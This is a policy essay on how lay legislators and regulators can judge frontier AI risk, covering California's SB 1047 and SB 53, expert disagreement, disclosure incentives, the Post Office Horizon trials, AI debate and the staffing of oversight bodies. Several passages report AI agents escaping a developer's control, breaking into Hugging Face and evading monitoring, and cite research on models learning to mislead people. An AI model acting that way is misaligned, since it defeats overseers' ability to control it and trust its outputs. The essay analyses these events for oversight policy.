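Lofgren criticised the bill for focusing on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks" such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) listed nine other California bills that dealt with such problems. Wiener also argued that the risks his bill addressed were tangible. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and a biologist at MIT expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

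The Assembly committee supported the bill and described the models it covered as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Nobody had measured a dangerous ability in a covered model, because there was no such model to test. Specialists could measure what existing models did, but had to guess how quickly models would improve.

The rest was a value judgment about how much evidence the state needed before acting. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not specify what evidence would be enough. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate. The two men could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about the bill if Calvin thought a catastrophe would be much worse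 than an unnecessary law.

### What happened next

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although he had criticised regulation by size a year earlier. His two decisions are compatible, because a badly placed threshold does less damage when it mainly triggers disclosure. Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

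After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California decided that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill fits the incident better. It required a report within 72 hours, did not require that anyone be hurt, and explicitly covered models acting on their own and critical failures of a developer's controls. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which is about as hard to measure as SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk". The main model may also have used too little compute for either bill to cover it.

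The incidents of 2026 make it much harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, especially since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. They are weaker evidence about the risk of mass casualties, and they don't show that SB 1047 would have prevented anything. They also don't show who reasoned well in 2024, when a legislator could reasonably have wanted either to wait for more evidence or to act before it arrived.

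On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not agents that read OpenAI's own secrets or switch off its monitoring. The omission may not matter much, because OpenAI separately asks for stronger protection of developers' internal controls, but a legislator could still ask why a failure of those controls should not be reportable too.

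In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November include verified shutdown procedures. Legislators who turn them into a bill will again have to decide whether a shutdown duty applies to copies that a developer has already released. To exempt those copies, they can reuse the phrase "controlled by a developer", which settled the question in 2024.

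## How can a reviewer without technical depth avoid being misled?

The legislators who voted on SB 1047 heard from eminent scientists on both sides and had no way to check most of their predictions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two specialists without first becoming one. Plato's Socrates had already wondered whether anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thinks a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind, though some philosophers have concluded that it always is. He argues that a layperson can find five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves, though all five have weaknesses.

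### Five kinds of evidence about experts

A reviewer can first look at how the experts argue. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. The expert who answers them probably knows more, but a fluent speaker or a well-coached witness can give the same impression without the knowledge.

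A reviewer can also count how many other experts agree with each side, but this works only if those experts reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to call a model safe when it is safe as when it is dangerous. A reviewer who began at 50% should be 80% confident that the model is safe after hearing her say so. A second, equally reliable and fully independent expert who agreed would raise that to 94%. If he merely repeats her opinion, the reviewer should stay at 80%, and a hundred more like him would add nothing. His agreement also adds nothing if he follows her only some of the time, provided he is as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right. Five professors who endorse a system card after reading only that card have this problem, because a result missing from the card would mislead them all.

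Credentials, the third kind of evidence, record what other experts thought of someone, so they share this weakness. They may also be in the wrong field.

The fourth is whether an expert has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed the conclusions, since companies may choose to study the drugs they expect to do well. Interests are fairly easy to discover, but often both experts have one. An AI company benefits from a reassuring result, and a safety group may find it easier to raise money if the danger looks serious. A whole field can also share a bias that outsiders will find hard to detect, such as a tendency to overstate its evidence to attract funding.

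Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see who was right. AI developers sometimes make predictions that outsiders could check in the same way, such as when a model will reach a certain benchmark score. But a novice can seldom get a full record, and no expert has one on whether a new model will cause a catastrophe.

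A later critique, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but is less hopeful than Goldman that they can judge the experts instead. An AI overseer's position is often harder still, because there may be no second expert to compare with the first, only a developer that has published some of its results and withheld others.

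### Treating silence as bad news

A reader can sometimes learn what a company has left out by assuming the worst. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses how a decision maker should treat information from people who want to influence the decision, and who can stay silent but can't lie because their statements can be verified.

Suppose every developer has run a safeguard test scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and each score is equally common. Each developer either publishes its true score or says nothing, and wants the reviewer to think as well of it as possible. The reviewer assumes that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers.

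| Developers that stay silent | Average score among them | Who would do better by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 | Those with 4 or 5 |
| Those with 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | Those with 3 |
| Those with 1 or 2 | 1.5 | Those with 2 |
| Those with 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developers with the best scores publish them first, which makes the rest look worse, so the best of the rest publish too. This continues until only the developers with the lowest score stay silent, and everyone can infer that score from their silence. The reviewer therefore learns every score without running a test or hearing from a rival expert.

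This works only if the developer cannot lie, which SB 53 helps ensure by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The reviewer must also know which results the developer would like to hide, and publishing must not be burdensome. Most importantly, the reviewer must know that the developer has a result to publish.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use a model in which this last condition fails, because some companies have no result and can't prove it. In the example above, suppose only half the developers ran the test. A silent developer may now have a bad score or no score, and those with no score would have averaged 3 if they had run the test. If developers with a score of 1 or 2 stay silent, the reviewer's best estimate for a silent developer is about 2.6, so a developer with a 2 is better off staying silent. If the reviewer knew that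 nine developers in ten had run the test, the estimate would fall below 2 and that developer would publish.

A reviewer can treat a developer's silence about a test as bad news only if they notice it, which takes enough technical depth to know which tests a competent developer would have run. A lay reader of the o3 system card had no reason to ask about a harder format of the virology test. Similarly, FAA officials could not ask for the simulator result that a Boeing pilot had called catastrophic if they did not know about it.

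People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested a simple version of this game. Players with information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, but many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI overseers get little such feedback because they rarely find out what a developer left out.

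### What an opponent adds

An opponent of the developer can make up for some of what the reviewer doesn't know. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. But the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that bears on the decision helps one side, which will want to reveal it. The opponent must have the facts to do this. A watchdog group that has seen only the published system card can't reveal a test result that the developer left out.

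Kartik and colleagues also warn that adding a second party can leave the decision maker worse off, even if it opposes the first. Suppose that publishing a test result would reveal trade secrets. A developer with a fairly good result may keep quiet, and the reviewer will then assume the result is worse than it is. If an opponent is also going to present evidence, the developer can expect that evidence to correct some of the reviewer's mistake, so the developer has less reason to publish. The reviewer may therefore lose more information from the developer than they gain from the opponent.

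The effect reverses when hiding a result costs money. Hiding a bad result makes a developer look better than it should, but the developer can expect the opponent's evidence to undo this, so it has less reason to hide the result. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators gave Honda in 2015 for failing to report deaths and injuries over 11 years. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which may be less than a frontier developer would lose by delaying a release. A legislature that wants to bring in opposing experts should therefore make concealment expensive too.

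### The Horizon trials

The British Post Office cases come close to a natural test of these ideas, because courts judged the same software with and without an informed opponent. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and prosecuted some subpostmasters. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) concerns 42 people convicted between 2003 and 2013, some of whom had pleaded guilty.

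In 1999, Parliament repealed a rule that made prosecutors prove a computer was reliable. English courts have since presumed that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), a briefing note, calls the challenge of producing that evidence frequently "insurmountable", particularly when a large institution runs the system. The evidence against Horizon was in Fujitsu's error logs, which the Post Office had a contractual right to obtain. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, counts hundreds of thousands of such records that the Post Office did not disclose until 2019. Lawyers for one subpostmaster, Seema Misra, repeatedly asked for more information about the system, according to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*. As far as the Court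 of Appeal could tell, none of the 42 defendants received any of the logs.

Each conviction then made Horizon look more reliable. In 2010 a senior Post Office manager defended the software by citing the record of successful prosecutions. But the courts had all started from the same presumption and lacked the same logs, so a hundred convictions were hardly better evidence than one. Goldman describes this problem in experts who repeat one another. The manager also considered an independent review, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would halt every prosecution.

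About 580 subpostmasters sued together, and the High Court held a trial in 2019 on whether Horizon worked. This time the judge had thousands of error logs and an IT expert from each side. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He identified 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts and found evidence that 22 of them had caused lasting errors.

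A reader can follow much of Fraser's reasoning without any knowledge of software. In 2001 subpostmasters reported "phantom transactions" that nobody had entered. Fujitsu blamed user error and closed the case with the words "No fault in product", but its own log recorded that Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch and seen the transactions. In another log, from 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote of a fault that "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser gave such entries great weight because they were candid and written at the time.

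The opposing experts helped the judge understand the logs. The Post Office's expert relied largely on a broad overview, which the judge thought amounted to little more than a claim that Horizon worked well most of the time. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. The claimants' expert disagreed, and the judge pointed to the many logs that showed possible effects on branch accounts. A system that is right nearly all the time can still ruin people. To use invented figures, a system that handles a billion transactions a year and gets one in a million wrong makes 1,000 errors a year, and the people affected by those errors will be overrepresented among those accused of theft.

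Several changes came at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Besides the logs and the experts, the claimants had lawyers who could cross-examine Fujitsu's staff over many days. A former Fujitsu engineer's evidence helped establish that the company could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The judge also had experience of technology disputes. But he needed access to the logs to quote them, and without an opposing expert he would have had only the Post Office's account of what they meant. Even he did not see everything, since Fujitsu handed over another 5,000 error logs after the trial ended.

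The Court of Appeal relied on his findings when it quashed 39 of the 42 convictions in 2021. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords complained of the "absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), though the government had by then consulted on changing it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the consultation, proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution, with closer scrutiny for more complex and less transparent systems. An AI regulator that accepts a developer's results unless someone proves them wrong makes much the same presumption as the English courts.

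### Judging between AI debaters

A reviewer who can't find or afford two human experts might have two AI models debate instead. Researchers first studied this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. One model argues for each answer, and a person who lacks the relevant information decides which is right.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and any quotations, which software checked against the text. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that in this setting the truth is easier to argue persuasively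 than a falsehood.

Similar experiments have had less success. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments written by people and found that judges did about as well without them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. These judges did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see, but the results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was being more capable.

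In Khan's experiment, the judge couldn't read the story but would have understood it, so a checked quotation could settle the point. A lay reviewer of a system card often has the opposite problem, since they can read every word but can't tell whether an inference from it is sound. Debate should therefore help this reviewer more with questions like "did the developer report the number of attempts?" than with "were the prompts good enough?"

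Debaters can also exploit arguments that are too long to check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes describes experiments with human debaters in which a dishonest one could build a long technical argument containing a mistake. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not find the faulty step, so the judge had no good way to choose between them. A dishonest debater could easily do the same with a safety case that has dozens of linked claims.

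More recent work has used factual claims rather than stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about subjects such as COVID-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Judges were more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a discussion with one, by up to about ten percentage points. This is encouraging because reviewers have prior opinions too. But published evidence had already settled these claims, whereas the evidence on a new model's dangers may be incomplete or held privately by the developer.

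### Using a model to read a system card

A simpler option is to give a system card to an AI model and ask what is wrong with it. This is quick and cheap, and the model may notice a missing baseline or a small sample that the reviewer overlooked. None of the experiments described here used system cards, so the evidence on how well this works is indirect.

A model's summary may be more confident than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they were based on. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly, for example by turning a finding about the people in one trial into a claim about people in general. Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem. Today's models are much stronger and may do better, but a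 reviewer could still miss an important qualification if a summary changes "we did not detect a ten-point gain" to "the model gives no meaningful help".

A model's mistakes can also be persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained on human approval, a common method. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People with a few minutes to check each answer became 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to reading questions, and 18 points more likely to accept wrong answers to programming problems. A reviewer who uses a model because they can't check the card themselves is in a similar position, and may be even less likely to catch a mistake.

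The safest way to use the model is to have it point to things the reviewer can look up. It could list every place where the card gives a number of attempts, compare two versions of a safety framework, or find the sentence that supports each claim in the summary. The reviewer should read those passages in the document itself, along with some the model did not select. When the model suggests a technical flaw, the reviewer can send it to the developer or a specialist as a question, without deciding whether the model is right.

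Consulting several AI models gives a reviewer some protection, but the models may have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Relying only on a model from the company under review would also be unwise.

### Procedures that replace depth

Some procedures let a reviewer rely less on their own judgment of technical evidence. Those that replace more technical depth also require more resources and access.

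A fixed reporting template substitutes for less technical expertise than the other methods do. Templates such as STREAM and audit cards list what a developer could have disclosed, which a reviewer must know before treating an omission as bad news. Anyone can see that "number of attempts" was left blank, and the reviewer can treat the blank as bad news until the developer explains it. Specialists still have to write the template and keep it up to date, and a developer can fill in every line about a bad test.

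Developers can further reduce the technical depth a reviewer needs by stating, before a test, what result would change their minds. The reviewer can then compare the result with that condition, much as they would compare a dishonesty score with xAI's limit. The condition has to be one that a dangerous model would probably trigger. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards if novices with the model do significantly better than novices without it. A trial as small as the one by Hong and colleagues could easily miss a real difference and leave the condition unmet. A statistician should therefore approve the condition once, before the test, and a lay reviewer can then apply it.

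Opposing experts go further because they look for flaws that the reviewer would not know to look for, including flaws in the template and the condition. The reviewer then follows the exchange and notes which objections go unanswered. The Horizon trial suggests that the opponent should get the developer's internal records as well as its published conclusions, and enough time to study them. The developer should not choose the opponent or limit what they may investigate, as OpenAI did with the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face incident. Even then, two good experts may disagree in a way the reviewer can't resolve.

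Independent repetition can resolve some of those disagreements, and it is the best substitute for technical depth. If a separate team runs the test again and gets a very different answer, the reviewer knows that something is wrong without understanding either team's methods. The second team needs access to the same version of the model, and should choose its own prompts and tools, because a team that copies the developer's method may also copy its mistakes. For example, repeating the laboratory test that Volkswagen's cars had passed would not have exposed the cheating.

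## When does an overseer need its own technical staff?

An agency without technical depth can pay another team to repeat a developer's test, but it still has to choose that team, decide what to ask, interpret the answer and act on it. If nobody at the agency understands the work, the agency will depend on that team much as a lay reader depends on the developer.

### What an agency can buy

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divide an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Outsiders can collect most of the evidence. The other two stages involve decisions that the agency has to make itself, even if it takes advice.

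| Task | Can the agency buy or borrow it? | Who it needs on its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Yes, from an auditor or a government testing institute | Nobody, if it can judge the result |
| Choosing the auditor | No | Someone who can tell a skilled tester from a fluent one |
| Framing the question | Only advice | Someone who can see what the question leaves out |
| Reading the answer | Partly | Someone who can find fault with the inference |
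| Acting when experts disagree | No | Someone who can explain the disagreement to the official who decides |

Deciding what an auditor should test takes more technical depth than it seems to. An AI agent is a model combined with other software, called a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A lawyer drafting an agency's audit contract would have no reason to mention the harness, and if the contract covered only "the model", the auditor could do excellent work and still miss much of what the agent can do.

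Some questions have no good answer yet, and an auditor may be slow to tell a paying client so. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) found that laws in the EU, the US and China relied on technical methods that did not exist or did not work reliably. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires state-of-the-art evaluations, but for many risks nobody had built an evaluation. The researchers argue that governments need technical staff to set priorities and to write and enforce workable rules.

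When two auditors disagree, a lay official can see whether their estimates fall on opposite sides of the agency's threshold, but finding out why they differ is harder. If, for example, one assumed that an attacker could retry and the other did not, the agency can ask both to repeat the calculation with the same assumption.

At a rough guess, an agency could probably handle all this with eight specialists, two each in machine learning, security, biology and statistics. They could not run a large testing program, but they could commission one and notice if the results were poor.

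### When governments do the testing themselves

Some industries are too dangerous to leave mostly to private auditors. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American and one European. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with few companies. In aviation, the government is heavily involved in all three stages of an audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

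The researchers estimated how many staff AI oversight would need by scaling each American agency's auditing staff to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for US generative AI in 2024.

| Regime | Government auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
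| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |

One paper concludes that AI oversight in a jurisdiction the size of the US could need hundreds of auditing staff. It scales staff numbers by industry revenue, which turns 40 nuclear cybersecurity staff into as many as 2,000. The paper acknowledges that this is crude, because an industry's revenue may have little to do with how much auditing it needs.

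They also assume that some tests will need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, which gives a similar answer. If five developers each had one model to test for four threats, testing them all at once would take up to 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 people. An agency could manage with fewer by staggering the tests, but developers might then have to wait.

The researchers propose that public bodies run the tests that involve severe risks, sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle standard benchmarks and most checks of a company's governance and security. This division seems sensible, but the study describes who does what in each industry and doesn't measure whether any of the regimes works.

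### The EU has the power but few people

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had most of the powers such an agency would want. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the AI Act lets the office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The office can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Act allows it to appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so it can hire testers and use its own legal power to get them access to the model.

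The office has opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on other developers' models, and from whistleblowers. These channels take few resources and help the office find out where to look. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

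Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36 in late July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure, telling a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. An undated Commission page puts the office's total at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The totals probably differ because they come from different dates.

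If a single test takes a dozen people, a unit of 36 could run three at a time, with nobody left to read documents. Someone in Brussels now has to judge the replies to the office's first formal requests to developers, which were titled "Simple request for information" but, according to Mätzler, were less simple than that title suggests.

Eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from AI Founders. Until then, AI Founders expects the Commission to act selectively and mostly in response to complaints. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, so even 160 staff would be fewer than one per model.

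Technical staff may be difficult to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that two early recruitment rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised posts in the office's compliance and safety units on one-year contracts that it could extend to a total of six years. A specialist would have to want the work very much to leave a permanent job at an AI company for one of these contracts.

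### The UK has the skill but needs permission

The UK's AI Security Institute still had skilled testers when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but they could not test the model beforehand because Anthropic did not give them access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, writes that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

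Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. It didn't directly explain why a British government tester was excluded. The company may have been cautious after a dispute with Washington that summer. Kelly (2026) recounts in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the US had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which in effect barred foreign users.

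Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). The request didn't cover Mythos 5.1, so it doesn't prove that Washington was behind the decision on that model. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra at the start of September, so the policy must have allowed some foreign testing, perhaps after an American review.

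The institute tested a version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release, so the loss of access was temporary. But the institute had no control over when it regained access.

One institute can provide technical support to many agencies. Jones reports that an earlier Mythos model prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone could use it to attack the financial system. Financial regulators know which failures would bring down a bank, but few need a permanent team that can test whether a model could cause them. The same applies to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. It needs a specialist to call when a developer reports an incident, but might not have enough work to keep a good one on staff.

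Sharing an institute makes good use of scarce specialists and leaves decisions with officials who know their own field. But if a developer or a foreign government cuts off the institute's access, every agency that relies on it loses its technical support at once. Some risks may also have no obvious regulator. A central bank will ask whether a model can break into banks, but has little reason to ask whether the model can escape its developer's control.

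### Evaluators inside the company

Also in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff, which a tester who receives a model shortly before its release cannot do.

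Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

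The first results show how much this last power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but readers can't check whether each redaction served it.

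METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An official reading the report therefore knows where the gaps are but has to trust METR about what is in them. Removing the redactions would not be enough for a lay official, because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. The official would need someone who could choose between them, or at least explain why the evidence doesn't settle the question.

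Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, which generally treat having lived with or dated the person under audit as a conflict. This is a strong argument against letting METR replace a regulator, but a weaker one against giving it access, since the public would know even less without it.

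Money creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

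There is good evidence that this would help. Esther Duflo and others (2013), cited by Stein and colleagues, ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show that pooled funding alone would be enough. AI evaluations are also harder to check than factory emissions.

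Other developers will soon have auditors too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire them by 31 December, and that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know what standard to apply. "Auditors or evaluators" could also mean anyone from accountants who check procedures to engineers who attack models. Their reports would deserve very different amounts of trust on questions such as whether a safeguard works.

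In these arrangements, the developer chooses who checks its claims. They can start before a legislature acts, use expertise that governments don't have, and reveal far more than a system card. But the evaluators can't stop a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. The law would give them access, but the government would have to find people skilled enough to use it.

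### Supervisors with legal powers

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Examiners are more independent than these evaluators, because they work for the government and the bank does not decide what they may report to the government. Lawyers call this kind of regulation "supervision", in which officials can demand information at any time and have wide discretion over what to investigate and how to respond.

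*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argues that governments should use supervision only as a last resort, because it gives officials so much discretion that they may be hard to hold accountable. Supervision must be able to achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation can, and that goal must matter more than the risk of giving officials such discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

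The Hugging Face incident supports the argument. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, during internal testing, and broke into Hugging Face in July. An agency that examined only finished models would have had no reason to visit in between, but a supervisor who regularly talked to OpenAI's safety staff might have heard about the agents' behaviour and asked why the test was continuing.

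Supervision is expensive, but there are few frontier developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size at five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, plus specialists to run tests. Not all of them would need to work on site. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants because much of what they inspect is physical, whereas British bank supervisors do much of their work from their own offices. An AI supervisor could read logs remotely and visit the company for tests that use the model's weights, which would avoid creating another copy that could be stolen.

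An inspector on site can still fail to understand a problem or act on it. The resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw a photograph of the corrosion without recognising the danger, and about 65 bank examiners at JPMorgan did not follow up hundreds of breached risk limits. These failures suggest that, besides access, a supervisor needs technical training and a duty to respond to warnings.

### Hiring from the companies

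The people who best understand frontier models often work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by the think tank CFG, notes that the UK and US institutes set a performance target of hiring people with experience at frontier companies. These recruits know how developers run their tests and what a system card is likely to leave out.

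Technical staff who come from industry may also bring their employers' assumptions. This is one form of regulatory capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees, and it can happen without corruption. Someone who spent years on a team that let tests continue while it investigated alerts might not question OpenAI's decision to do the same on 27 June, while an outsider might ask why the test was still running.

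Officials who hope to work next for the company they oversee have a more direct conflict. The AI Office's six-year limit guarantees some turnover, which may stop staff from growing too close to one developer. But it also means every contract specialist has to think about their next employer, and the developers are likely to offer the best-paid jobs.

Bank and nuclear regulators have several ways to limit capture. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before joining a company they have supervised, and have other officials review their work. They can also examine the same issue at several companies at once, which makes it easier to notice when one company's normal practice is unusual. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a supervisor who moves after five years takes away knowledge of a company's systems that a successor may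 need months to acquire, and a long waiting period may put off good candidates.

Even independent technologists have blind spots. An office of security specialists may examine a model's hacking skills much more closely than its knowledge of virology. It may also look for technical answers to partly political questions, as the task force on a national AI research facility did when it devoted most of its report to how to build one. Reuel and colleagues call for more technical staff in government but reject the idea that technology alone can solve the problems AI creates. They want engineers to work with people from law, politics and other fields.
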